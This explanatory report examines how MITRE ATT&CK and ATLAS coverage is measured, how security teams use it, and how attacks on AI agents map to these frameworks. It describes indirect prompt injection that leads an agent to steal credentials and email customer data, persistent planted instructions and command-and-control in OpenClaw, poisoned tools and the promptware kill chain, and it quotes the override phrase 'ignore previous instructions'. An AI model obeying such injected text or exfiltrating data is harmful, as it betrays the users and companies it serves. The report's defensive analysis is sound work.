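No, because a rule usually detects only some of the ways to carry out a technique, and analysts may stop reading its alerts if harmless activity sets it off too often. But many teams colour a cell of the matrix green as soon as they have one rule labelled with that technique, then report the share of green cells as their coverage. In 2022, a team with rules for 100 of ATT&CK's 191 techniques could have reported 52% coverage even if those rules caught no intruders.

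Buyers use these figures too. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge the products they had deployed. The researchers found 19 vendors that mentioned ATT&CK in their marketing. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

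### What the rules in real products cover

In October 2022, Virkud and colleagues collected rules from the EDR tool Carbon Black and the SIEM products Splunk and Elastic. They also examined Sigma, a public collection with hundreds of contributors. The last column of the table counts only rules that their developers rated high or critical.

| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage | Coverage with highly rated rules only |
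|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (by severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (by risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (by risk) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% (by criticality) |

The last column is a poor way to compare products because the ratings measure different things. Severity is the damage an attack could do, while risk also accounts for how likely the alert is to be a real attack. Still, for Splunk and Elastic, about half of the coverage came only from rules that their own developers didn't rate highly.

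One Splunk rule fires whenever someone runs curl or wget, two ordinary programs for downloading files. Its developers rated its confidence at 10 out of 100 and its risk at 1 out of 100, but it still counts towards coverage of Ingress Tool Transfer, the technique of bringing tools into a network.

A single rule can also turn several cells green. Another Splunk rule, which looks for PowerShell started by certain Windows processes, has six technique labels under five tactics. About 15% of the commercial rules had more than one label. Carbon Black, by contrast, had 142 rules for one technique, and together they turned only one cell green.

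Coverage therefore has to be tested against attacks. Virkud and colleagues mention an earlier test in which Karantzas and Patsakis tried four attack scenarios on eleven endpoint products. Every product missed at least one attack.

### Why 53 techniques had no rule

Of the 191 techniques, 53 (28%) had no rule in any of the three commercial rule sets. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and its advice on detecting them, and agreed on the likely reasons for the missing rules. Some techniques had more than one reason.

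| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection would be ineffective, often because of false alarms | 21 | Malware that runs only on its intended target |
| The target is not an ordinary computer in the network | 13 | Taking over cloud servers for use in an attack |
| The rule would depend on the customer's own applications | 9 | Stealing an application's access token |
| MITRE's detection advice was too vague | 9 | Collecting data from a configuration repository |
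| The activity takes place on someone else's platform | 8 | Reading about a company on social media |
| Detection would require tracing causes through a chain of events | 4 | Changing a company's cloud servers |
| Hardware, removable media or human behaviour | 7 | Copying data from a USB drive |
| Unknown | 2 | Reading a browser's saved information |

MITRE had warned that its suggested detections were ineffective for 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row. A vendor could still write a rule for each of those 14 and advertise higher coverage, but its customers would get more false alarms.

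Of the 13 Privilege Escalation techniques, 12 had a rule in at least one product, but only four of the nine Exfiltration techniques did. A team tracing a stolen model could therefore detect the break-in but have no alert for the theft. The gaps are also a problem for RapSheet, which works by connecting alerts. Its design assumes that a product will provide alerts for every tactic, which Virkud and colleagues consider highly unlikely.

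The study covers only endpoint rules, and most leading products keep their rules secret. Its list of reasons may also be out of date. In October 2025, MITRE replaced the detection notes in ATT&CK with more structured detection strategies, which could make it easier to write rules for some of the 53 techniques.

Companies seem to have even fewer rules than the products offer. According to Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, 13% of the rules that companies have can never fire, for instance because a log lacks a field that the rule needs. Manual searches can fail for the same reason. An article from the training organisation SANS describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, which those logs don't contain.

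Help Net Security also reports that companies already collect enough telemetry to detect over 90% of techniques. Many of those records can't show intent, so that figure is probably an upper limit.

### The same threat under different labels

Coverage also depends on how each vendor labels its rules. Virkud and colleagues compared the technique labels for 37 threats, such as specific malware or intrusion groups, that at least two of the commercial products named in their rules. For 19 of the threats, no two products shared a technique. The products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all the threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%.

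These figures exaggerate the disagreement about any one action, because an intrusion group takes many actions and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. The researchers' examples of closely matching rules are more convincing.

In one case, a single Windows command sets off a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label it "Access Token Manipulation", while Splunk labels it both "Command and Scripting Interpreter" and "Create or Modify System Process". All these labels are reasonable, but a customer who added Splunk to Elastic could mark two more techniques as covered without detecting anything new. Together, the three products cover 138 techniques, or 72%, and some of the increase over any single product may come from these differences in labeling.

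Another pair of rules match nearly the same uses of nslookup, a program that finds internet addresses. Elastic puts its rule under Command and Control, and Splunk puts its rule under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic might therefore look for the server controlling the machine, and one using Splunk for stolen data.

One MITRE employee told Virkud and colleagues that varied labels might even be a good thing. The researchers accept that varied labels are unlikely to trouble experienced analysts who use ATT&CK to explain an attack. The variation is a bigger problem for coverage figures, which rely on a green cell meaning the same thing in every product.

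### MITRE's new measure

MITRE has long warned users not to treat ATT&CK as a bingo card. *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, by the research firm Forrester, argues that detecting one instance of a technique doesn't show that a team can detect its other variations. For example, Process Injection can be performed in several ways, and a team would have to research and test every known one before it could claim to cover the technique.

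In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released a way to measure how much of a technique a team's rules detect. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls each distinct way of carrying out a technique an implementation. For example, an intruder can create a Windows scheduled task with PowerShell, schtasks.exe, a registry edit or an XML file. These leave different traces, so a rule for one may miss the others. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8.

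Suppose an attack has five steps, the attacker can carry out each step in eight equally likely ways, and a team's rules detect two of the eight for every step. The team's map is completely green for this attack. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one rule fires is 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). The chance that all five steps trigger alerts is about 0.1% (0.25⁵), and on average only 1.25 steps do.

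Such a team has a fairly good chance of noticing the attack, but it will have to search its records to find most of the steps. A real attacker may also do better than choosing at random. Many rules are public, so the attacker could read them and pick one of the other six ways every time.

Feffer adds two measures of how good a rule is, which she groups under the name detection quality:

- Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the activity that the rule looks for. A rule that looks for a particular file name is weak because the attacker can rename the file.
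- Precision is how well that activity separates attackers from ordinary users. A rule for every new scheduled task would be hard to avoid, but legitimate software creates such tasks all the time.

An earlier version of the Center's method, *Summiting The Pyramid*, has five levels of robustness. The lowest is short-lived values that an attacker can easily change. The second is details of a tool the attacker brings, and the third is details of a tool already on the system. The fourth is activity that some implementations of the technique require, and the fifth is activity that the technique itself requires. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) gives an example with two public rules for session enumeration, in which an intruder finds out who is logged in to which machines. One rule matches details of a particular tool, and the other matches the behaviour.

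The Center's software, the Detection Coverage Calculator, reads rules in Sigma's format and calculates all three measures. It looks up robustness and precision in a table of standard scores, so its "precision" is an estimate rather than the share of a team's alerts that turned out to be real. The same rule could produce few false alerts at one company and many at another.

The list of implementations is also uncertain, because the Center used a language model to extract it from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small attack tests. A score of 8/8 means that the rules detect all eight listed implementations, but an attacker could use a ninth. The score also weights every implementation equally, so rules that detect the two most common implementations score no better than rules that detect the two rarest.

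The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried the method in two case studies. In the first, it examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs, and concluded that their ATT&CK labels alone weren't enough to judge the depth or quality of the coverage. In the second, it examined the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American critical infrastructure. It found that rules with high technique coverage can still have gaps in implementation coverage, as well as weak robustness and precision.

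Volt Typhoon is a demanding test because the group relies on "living off the land", using tools already on the victim's systems, so rules that recognise an attacker's own malware are of little use. Both studies come from the organisation that developed the measure, and they support its criticism of coverage better than its new scores. A stronger test would be whether teams with higher scores detect more attacks in an independent exercise.

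### Is full coverage a sensible aim?

Some techniques may not be worth writing a rule for. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources of statistics on attackers' techniques, published in 2022 and 2023. It found that 36% of ATT&CK's techniques and 85% of its sub-techniques appeared in none of them.

Attackers probably do use some of these techniques rarely, but the statistics alone don't show that a team should spend its time on the others, because the sources can report only what somebody noticed. Companies that manage customers' security or respond to incidents reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on telemetry or public information. A technique could easily be missing from the statistics because products can't detect it. Many sources may also have recorded only the parent technique, which would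 help explain the very high figure for sub-techniques.

Cyentia treats the missing techniques as a gap in defenders' knowledge, not as proof that they can be ignored. A reasonable compromise is to start with techniques that many sources report, then add rarer ones that would do serious damage in the team's own systems. For example, a company that sells access to a model might add model extraction even if no industry report mentions it.

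Common techniques can be hard to cover. The sources most often reported Account Discovery, Command and Scripting Interpreter, and System Owner/User Discovery. Administrators also use all three in their ordinary work, just as the help desk used network commands in the constructed log.

Full coverage is also hard to verify. Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean* (2026) points out that testing some techniques requires physical access and testing others could damage live systems.

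### Agent Threat Rules: 91.8% coverage and 0% recall

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open collection of more than 400 rules for detecting attacks on AI agents. The rules examine text such as a prompt or the arguments of a tool call. SAFE-MCP is a catalogue of attacks on systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to tools. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, the rules map to 78 of the 85 techniques in SAFE-MCP, or 91.8%.

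The project also publishes the recall of its rules, here the share of attacks they detect, on several collections of test prompts:

| Collection | Recall |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks found in the wild, from NVIDIA's testing tool garak | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 66.0% |
| All types of test in garak | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 1.3% |
| PromptBench | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 0.0% |

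The rules use regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. A rule that matches "ignore" followed by "previous instructions" will catch "Ignore all previous instructions", but not "Set aside what you were told earlier" or the same order in French. All three give a language model the same order, but the rule only compares characters. People who use jailbreaks in the wild often copy them from one another, so the same phrases recur, which probably helps explain the 98.0%.

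Adam Lin, who maintains ATR, told Help Net Security that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests. A rule's author writes tests for the pattern they have in mind, so the rule can pass all of them and still miss a reworded version of the same attack.

Some of the low scores are only weak evidence against the rules, because AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench centre on requests for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. A plain request of this kind contains no attempt to take over an agent, so a rule for prompt injection has nothing to detect. A company would want its model to refuse the request, but refusal is a different defence. This explanation doesn't apply to PromptInject, which tests prompt injection.

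Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. A rule that flagged every prompt would have a recall of 100%, so a team choosing between rule sets should also test them on its own harmless prompts.

MITRE's new measure would be difficult to apply here. There may be eight main ways to create a scheduled task, but there is no practical limit to the ways of wording an instruction, so the fraction has no obvious denominator. Nearly any rule that matches exact words would also have low robustness, because the attacker chooses the words. A rule that looks at what the agent does next, such as emailing customer data to a new address, should be harder to avoid. ATR's developers acknowledge the gap and recommend combining the rules with limits on agents' credentials, isolated environments for running code, and human review of risky actions.

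### Using a coverage map to plan tests

Despite these problems, a coverage map is a quick way to find where a team has no rules. Software can count labels in a few seconds, whereas testing every technique could take months. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) lists how many rules each of four public collections has for every technique.

*Dialing in Your Detection Coverage with MITRE ATT&CK* (2021) is a first-hand account from the security company Gigamon. The author used to write rules for whatever "felt right" or was in the news, but later measured existing coverage about four times a year and used the gaps to plan new rules for the next three to twelve months. The author reports that this led to better rules, but Gigamon sells a detection product, and the account doesn't compare the attacks caught before and after the change.

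A map can also show where a team should buy or build something other than another rule. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, Forrester doubts vendors' claims of 100% coverage in MITRE's product evaluations, but says the results can show a team where it needs, for example, better email or identity security. NetSPI's *How to Paint a Comprehensive Threat Detection Landscape* recommends recording separately whether a team logs, detects and prevents each technique, and whether a detection leads to an alert and a response. A technique that is logged well but has no rule needs a different fix from one that has a rule whose alerts nobody sees.

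An empty cell is generally more informative than a green one, but a team should check it before writing a new rule, because an existing rule may detect the same behaviour under another label. Some cells will also stay empty whatever the team does. The company in the constructed case can't write a rule to detect an attacker preparing requests on the attacker's own computer, so marking that part of AI Attack Staging as unobservable would be clearer than colouring it red.

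The team can treat each green cell as a claim to test. Suppose the company that sells a complaint-sorting model has a rule for model extraction. The team could send 300,000 queries from one test account over a weekend, then spread the same number over 100 accounts. If the rule catches only the first attempt, the green cell covers only one of the two methods, and the team knows to work next on detecting queries spread over many accounts.

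## Do teams that use a matrix respond faster or better?

Teams that use a matrix may respond faster or better, but no controlled experiment seems to have shown it. A suitable experiment would have analysts investigate the same incident with and without tactic labels, or with and without links between the alerts. A company may have run one without publishing it. The closest published studies test other kinds of help for analysts or have no comparison group, and all of them concern conventional networks. Some response plans for machine learning systems draw on ATLAS, but there is little sign that anyone has measured their effect.

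### What would count as a better response

Four outcomes matter most:

- Time to detect is the time between the attacker's first action and the moment the team recognises an attack. In the constructed case, the attacker logged in as ortiz on the morning of 3 March and server h-212 failed on the evening of 20 March, so it was at least 17 and a half days.
- Time to contain runs from that moment until the attacker can do no more harm. Resetting Ortiz's password wouldn't stop the clock, because the attacker could still send requests as test-17.
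- Reconstruction is the share of the attacker's steps that the analysts find. It needs a second count, of steps they add that never happened.
- Wrong actions include locking out an innocent employee, replacing a healthy model, or leaving a stolen token active because the case looked closed.

A team can improve one of these at the expense of another. Analysts who disconnect every machine at the first alert will contain attacks quickly but make many mistakes.

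The average time to detect can get worse as a team gets better. Suppose a team finds four intrusions in a year, each after five days, and misses one other. The next year it again finds four after five days each, plus one that has been going on for 100 days. Its average rises from 5 days to 24, although it now misses none.

### Experiments with analysts

The 167% improvement in junior analysts' odds of a correct verdict, mentioned earlier, comes from the best-controlled of these tests. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) gave ten junior analysts at a commercial security operations centre 80 alerts each, from a pool of 200. Some followed the researchers' four-stage procedure and the others worked as usual. If analysts working as usual got 60% of verdicts right, odds 167% higher would mean 80%.

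The procedure doesn't use ATT&CK, so the result supports giving analysts some structure, not a matrix in particular. The analysts only had to decide whether an alert deserved a senior colleague's attention, so the test didn't measure reconstruction or containment. The 800 judgements came from only ten people, so one or two unusually good analysts could have made a big difference. The answer key came from a tier 2 analyst at the centre, where a tier 2 analyst had also helped write the procedure, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with that person's way of working.

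The same research group later built the procedure into a software tool and tested it in *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (Kersten, Darré and colleagues, 2025). They had 57 students examine three alerts, some with the tool and some without. Those with the tool understood the attacks more accurately and took no longer. This study comes closer to testing reconstruction, but the participants were students and the tool doesn't use ATT&CK either.

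Băbălău and colleagues (2024) did use stage labels in *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs*. They interviewed six analysts from the security company Northwave and showed them graphs from an extended version of SAGE. One graph, from a penetration test (a break-in that a company commissions to test its defences), labelled alerts with ATT&CK tactics and techniques. All six analysts explained the attack correctly. One said that a single OS Credential Dumping alert would normally pass for a false positive, but that the chain of events leading up to it suggested something bigger.

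However, the software had already connected the alerts, so the analysts only had to read the result. Nobody worked from a plain list of the same alerts. The researchers chose not to compare the software with existing tools because, they said, none on the market could both trace an attack's path and forecast its next step.

The interviews also showed that a graph can change what analysts recommend. When they saw a series of low-severity scans, they advised checking the machine and closing unnecessary ports. When they then saw a forecast that the attacker had an 87.5% chance of going on to manipulate data, they advised isolating the machine. That is a good decision if the forecast is right, but in a separate test, the best forecasting method had the correct stage among its top three predictions only 58% of the time when the next step was a serious one. We can't tell from the interviews how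 often analysts would isolate a machine unnecessarily.

### Opinions, exercises and before-and-after reports

In *SherAgent* (2026), ten practitioners rated a tool that uses a language model to trace alerts back to their origin. They gave its reports an average of 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy and clarity, and half said it saved them more than ten minutes. They know the tool well because they check its results in their daily work, but nobody timed them with and without it. The tool isn't based on ATT&CK.

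Before-and-after reports are less subjective if they use measured times, but it's hard to tell what caused the change. Suppose a company starts mapping its alerts to ATT&CK, and its average time to contain an attack falls from ten days to four. In the same year, it hires two senior analysts and buys an EDR tool that can disconnect a computer with one click. The matrix could account for all of the six-day improvement or none of it. If the company adopted the matrix after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been better anyway. Comparing companies that use a matrix with companies that don't has a similar problem, because a well-funded team is more likely to have the matrix, the tools and the staff.

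One such account comes from the Gigamon author who reported writing better rules after measuring coverage. More may follow, because in February 2026 Cunningham and Feffer asked users of MITRE's telemetry guidance to report changes in false positives, workload and missed detections. These reports would be weak evidence of a benefit, since there is no comparison group and teams may be more likely to report good results.

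The big advantage of exercises that pair attackers with defenders is that the attackers know exactly what they did. If they keep a log, the defenders can work out how long detection took and what share of the steps they found. But a team may do better in its second exercise because it has learned the attackers' habits, not because it adopted a matrix in between. Running an identical attack against several teams would help separate these explanations. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) plans to release its code for rehearsing attacks on AI systems and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's software for automating such exercises.

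### ATLAS in response plans

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is a guide for teams responding to attacks on language models and AI agents. It recommends ATLAS for identifying likely attacks on each part of a system, choosing attacks to practise against, and sharing lessons with MITRE after an incident. It makes little use of ATLAS in its instructions for the incident itself. Analysts classify the incident using the framework's own categories and choose containment measures, such as disabling an AI agent's tools, mainly by type of system.

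The framework maps its case studies to ATLAS but does not use ATLAS's identifiers. It numbers data poisoning AT1050, but MITRE's identifiers start with AML.T, so an analyst who searched MITRE's data file for AT1050 would find nothing. It also uses AT1081 for two different techniques, and for a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, it lists ATT&CK-style numbers under the ATLAS heading.

One of its playbooks (step-by-step instructions for a particular type of incident) deals with poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model looks up documents or database entries before answering. Suppose an online shop has an assistant that recommends products. A competitor attaches misleading tags to the shop's most popular kettle, so the assistant stops finding it. The competitor needs no access to the model. The framework's case study labels this kind of tampering as data poisoning,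 and the playbook then goes as follows:

1. Software checks new tags and flags those on the kettle as suspicious. If it flags nothing, the playbook ends here.
2. The shop removes the kettle from the index that the assistant searches.
3. It alerts the team responsible for tags.
4. Someone reviews the tags and removes, corrects or approves them.
5. The shop rebuilds the index with the corrected tags.
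6. It records the incident and keeps watching for similar ones.

This would probably repair the kettle's entry. But the second step hides the kettle from customers, which is what the competitor wanted. According to the framework, attackers can hide popular items more easily than they can promote obscure ones. If the shop keeps old versions of its tags, restoring them straight away would be better. The playbook also has no step for finding out who added the tags or what else they changed, although one of the main reasons to use a matrix is to search for the attacker's steps before and after the poisoning.

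The label isn't enough to choose the right playbook either. The framework also uses AT1050 for false information in an AI agent's memory, where the remedy is to delete the memories and perhaps reset the agent. Its separate playbook for poisoned training data covers only scanning the data and having a person review the results. A team would have to add the steps of removing the poisoned data and returning to an earlier model, which are part of the framework's general advice.

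Neither the poisoned-tags playbook nor its case study includes response times or error rates. Researchers have seldom tested playbooks even for conventional attacks, and Kersten and colleagues note that playbooks tend to go out of date or cover only generic cases. A team could test the poisoned-tags playbook by tampering with a few tags in a copy of its shop and timing the repair. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends measuring response times in drills.

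### Are organisations prepared?

Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) write in *When the Playbook Breaks* that most security organisations have mature playbooks for ransomware and hijacked business email, but far fewer know what they would do if an AI tool were compromised. This is the view of consultants at Deloitte Italy. It's plausible, but they don't say how many organisations are unprepared. Microsoft's figure of 25 out of 28 businesses without the right tools is from 2020 and doesn't cover response plans.

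Even a well-equipped team can fail to trace an attack if records are missing. At the centre that uses *SherAgent*, records that had passed their deletion date accounted for 62% of the incorrect results that the researchers analysed. The problem was worst in cloud systems, where the centre has to delete logs sooner because there are so many. Machine learning teams face the same problem if they delete prompts early.

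RAID-AI, a free online assessment, could help a team find such gaps. Behnaz Karimi and Yuvaraj Govindarajulu, who work on AI security at OWASP, designed it for attacks by ransomware that targets AI systems, such as ENCFORGE. Users rate their controls from 0 to 5 in general areas, such as recovery and training, and in AI-specific areas, such as data and tools. They can also map attacks to ATT&CK and ATLAS.

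As Infosecurity Magazine reports, RAID-AI doesn't connect to a company's systems or check the answers. A team could give itself a 4 for recovery without ever having tried to restore a model from a backup. A self-assessment also can't show whether teams with higher scores recover faster. The scores are best used to start a discussion between security staff and machine learning engineers, which is roughly what Karimi suggests.

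Sharing incidents could also help teams prepare. In *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) say MITRE's Secure AI project aims to spread news of AI vulnerabilities quickly this way. Technique labels in a report would show other teams what to look for in their own logs. But Krawczyk and colleagues found the public records patchy. By March 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents, most without the optional classifications, and AVID had only ten visible reports. The Coalition for Secure AI says privacy rules can discourage companies from sharing, because someone has to anonymise the data.

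NIST's *AI Incident Management* describes plans for updated advice on responding to attacks on AI systems and for separate recommendations on misuse and malfunctions. It lists ATLAS among the existing resources.

### A trial that could settle the question

A good trial would separate the effect of tactic and technique labels from the effect of linking alerts by cause. Each analyst would investigate four incidents of similar difficulty: one from a flat alert log, one from a flat log with labels, one from linked alerts, and one from linked alerts with labels. The researchers would vary the order of the formats and which incident came with each, so that neither practice nor an easy incident would favour one format.

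Kersten and colleagues' method of creating data would work well here. They inserted ten attacks into two and a half weeks of real records from an organisation with more than 1,500 machines. The new trial should use records from a company that trains and serves its own models, and include attacks such as model theft and poisoned training data alongside conventional intrusions. It should also include harmless events that look suspicious, such as a retraining job, because otherwise analysts could never mistakenly respond to an attack that didn't happen.

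Scorers should check the analysts' answers against the attackers' logs, without knowing which format each analyst used. The labels should come from other analysts or ordinary software, with their mistakes left in, because perfect labels would make a matrix look more useful than it is in practice. All the analysts should get the same amount of training, or the trial might only show that training helps.

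The number of analysts needed depends on how much their results vary. For a comparison of each analyst's scores with and without labels, a common approximation is:

number of analysts = 7.84 × (s ÷ d)²

Here d is the smallest average improvement worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the analysts' individual improvements. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of d, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If labels help analysts find 10 percentage points more of an attack's steps and s is 25 points, the trial would need 49 analysts. With only ten, it could reliably detect only an improvement of about 22 points or more, so finding no benefit wouldn't rule out a smaller one.

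Such a trial could measure how well analysts reconstruct an attack, what wrong actions they take and how long they need, but not how long a real team takes to notice an attack when nobody has told it to look. To measure that, a company that monitors many customers' networks could introduce labels for a few customers at a time, in random order, while keeping its staffing and tools the same for all of them. Throughout, hired attackers would stage unannounced attacks on customers with and without labels. If linked alerts with labels worked no better than linked alerts alone, security teams would gain more from recording causes than from mapping techniques.

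## Do the matrices fit attacks on AI agents and attacks by them?

ATLAS fits attacks on AI agents fairly well, because MITRE has added many techniques for them since early 2025. ATT&CK covers most of what attackers do with AI's help, since a login with a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or a program enters it. But neither matrix has a good place to record how fast an attack moved, or whether a person or a program chose each step.

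### One poisoned document

An agent can do damage with the permissions that make it useful. Suppose a company's purchasing agent can browse the web, read customer files and send email. An employee asks it to compare two suppliers' prices, but one supplier's online price list contains hidden text that tells the agent to do something else. The model receives the request and the price list together as text, and it may follow the instructions in both.

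The table maps the session onto ATLAS. It uses the tactics and techniques that MITRE (2026) listed in its investigation of another agent, OpenClaw.

| What the agent does | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the price list | Initial Access | Drive-by Compromise |
| Follows the hidden text | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Reads the passwords and keys in its own settings | Credential Access | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
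| Gathers customer records | Collection | Data from AI Services |
| Emails them to an outside address | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The attacker never logs in, and the agent never exceeds its permissions. The whole attack could be over in a minute.

All five steps here share one account and one session, so they are easy to connect, unlike the events in the constructed case of the stolen placement model, which were 16 days apart and under different accounts. But each step looks like ordinary work, as in Zenity's exercise with a customer service agent. The analyst also needs a record of the text the agent read, because the supplier may have changed the price list since then.

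The team can use the Credential Access row to see that it should replace every key the agent could read, since resetting the employee's password would achieve little. The table also shows where a simple restriction could have stopped the theft. If the agent had needed a person's approval to send email after reading an outside web page, the last step would probably have failed even though the model had followed the hidden text.

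### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people use as a personal assistant through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In February 2026, MITRE published a quick investigation of four cases:

| Date | What researchers found or showed | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet | Saved credentials, and full control of the container running the agent |
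| 26 January | A "skill", an add-on that users share, could carry a hidden malicious prompt | The ability to run code on the user's system |
| 1 February | One click on a link could change the agent's settings | Control of the user's computer, outside the agent's isolated environment |
| 3 February | A web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent | Remote control of the agent |

The last case comes from *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, by the security company HiddenLayer. A web page gets the agent to install the attacker's instructions in one of the agent's own files, and the agent then waits for orders from the attacker's server. Closing the session wouldn't remove those instructions, so a team would have to check the agent's files before using it again. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS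 case study, lists 18 steps and 17 techniques, including the attacker's preparations before the agent opens the page.

MITRE reports that the investigation produced seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but doesn't identify them. One candidate is AI Agent (AML.T0108), which covers using a victim's agent to receive and carry out an attacker's commands. According to MITRE's data file, it dates from 30 January 2026, between the first case and the report. "Unique" seems too strong, since other agents also store credentials and run commands.

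MITRE listed the mitigations for three techniques in its table, including changing an agent's configuration, as "Still Under Investigation". A team could already have used the technique names to describe an attack, but would have had to work out the defence itself.

MITRE also drew the four cases as a graph to find the techniques attackers rely on, which *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls "chokepoint techniques". The common ones were prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing its configuration. This is a sensible way to choose defences, but the sample is very small, and all four cases are researchers' findings or demonstrations.

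### Poisoned tools

ATLAS has continued to grow since the OpenClaw report. In the second case, the researchers exploited weaknesses in the skill registry's API to make their skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. In March 2026, MITRE added AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation, which covers the use of trust signals such as downloads to get people to adopt a malicious component. On the same day it added AI Agent Tool Poisoning, and in July it divided that technique into three sub-techniques:

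- Definition and Instructions (Demonstrated): the description that tells the model how to use the tool contains malicious instructions.
- Implementation (Realized): the tool's code secretly does something extra.
- Runtime Response (Feasible): the tool returns results meant to mislead the model.

An analyst tracing an attack can use these distinctions to decide which records to check. For example, MITRE describes an email tool that sends the right message but adds the attacker as a hidden recipient. The model has followed no malicious instruction, so a log of its prompts would look normal. The analyst would need the mail server's records or the tool's code. If the tool's description were poisoned instead, the evidence would be in the text the model received, which may differ from what the user saw.

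### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that "prompt injection" has become too broad a name for attacks that now behave like malware. They propose the term "promptware" for input that makes a language model carry out malicious actions, and divide such attacks into seven stages. The table compares these stages with ATLAS and shows how many of the study's 36 cases, from February 2023 to January 2026, include each one.

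| Stage | What happens | Nearest ATLAS tactic | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions reach the model | Initial Access or Execution | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions get the model past its restrictions | Privilege Escalation or Defense Evasion | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model works out which tools and data it can reach | Discovery | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive in the agent's memory or in documents it reads | Persistence | 17 |
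| Command and control | The agent fetches new instructions from the attacker | Command and Control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | Lateral Movement | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, spends money or runs code | Collection, Exfiltration or Impact | 36 |

Some names that the two models share could mislead an analyst who uses both. Reconnaissance in ATLAS means gathering information to plan an attack, but in the promptware model it happens after the malicious text has reached the application, so it is closer to ATLAS's Discovery. Privilege escalation in the promptware model means getting the AI model to do something it was already able to do but had been trained or told to refuse, so an analyst who searched for an account with new permissions would find nothing.

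Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip or combine stages of their kill chain, whereas in the stricter version from Hutchins and colleagues, every phase had to succeed in order. But Brodt and colleagues do say that command and control requires persistence, and this one firm dependency could help with tracing. In a 2024 demonstration, a researcher stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it return repeatedly to a web page for new commands. An analyst who saw only the repeated visits could infer that stored instructions were causing them, and search ChatGPT's memory. Deleting the web page would stop that set of commands but leave the stored instructions in place.

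The promptware model's seven stages give a quick overview of what an application would allow an attacker to do. If an agent has no long-term memory and can't send messages, an attacker has fewer ways to stay in it or spread from it. ATLAS is usually more useful for tracing because it has more detail. The promptware model has no separate stage for stealing credentials, so a trace that used it would lack the row that showed the purchasing company it had to replace its keys.

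An investigation may also need ATT&CK. In two of the 36 cases, prompt injection led the agent to install ordinary malware, which then handled the remote control. The language model was no longer involved after that, so the rest of the attack was a conventional intrusion.

The cases became longer over time. None of the three from 2023 had four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 to January 2026. These add up to 22 cases with four or more stages, although the study's abstract gives 21. No case had more than five. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the trend partly reflects what researchers were trying to show. It's still plausible that attacks have become longer, since agents now have more permissions to misuse.

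### Frameworks for systems with several agents

In a multi-agent system, one agent may read a document, a second may decide what to do and a third may do it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to such systems on a three-point scale. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office had the highest coverage for the systems' development and operation.

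The study's summary discusses ATLAS as background but gives no separate score for it. Across all frameworks, the average score was 1.23 for threats from non-determinism (the same input can lead agents to act differently) and 1.34 for data leakage. The researchers had expected at least 2.

The 65.3% figure is probably the leading framework's average score divided by the maximum, rather than the share of threats it covers. The researchers also say that no framework covers the majority of any category of threat, which seems impossible if the leader covers almost two-thirds of all threats. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, an average of 1.96 would give 65.3%, and a framework that covered no threats would still get 33%.

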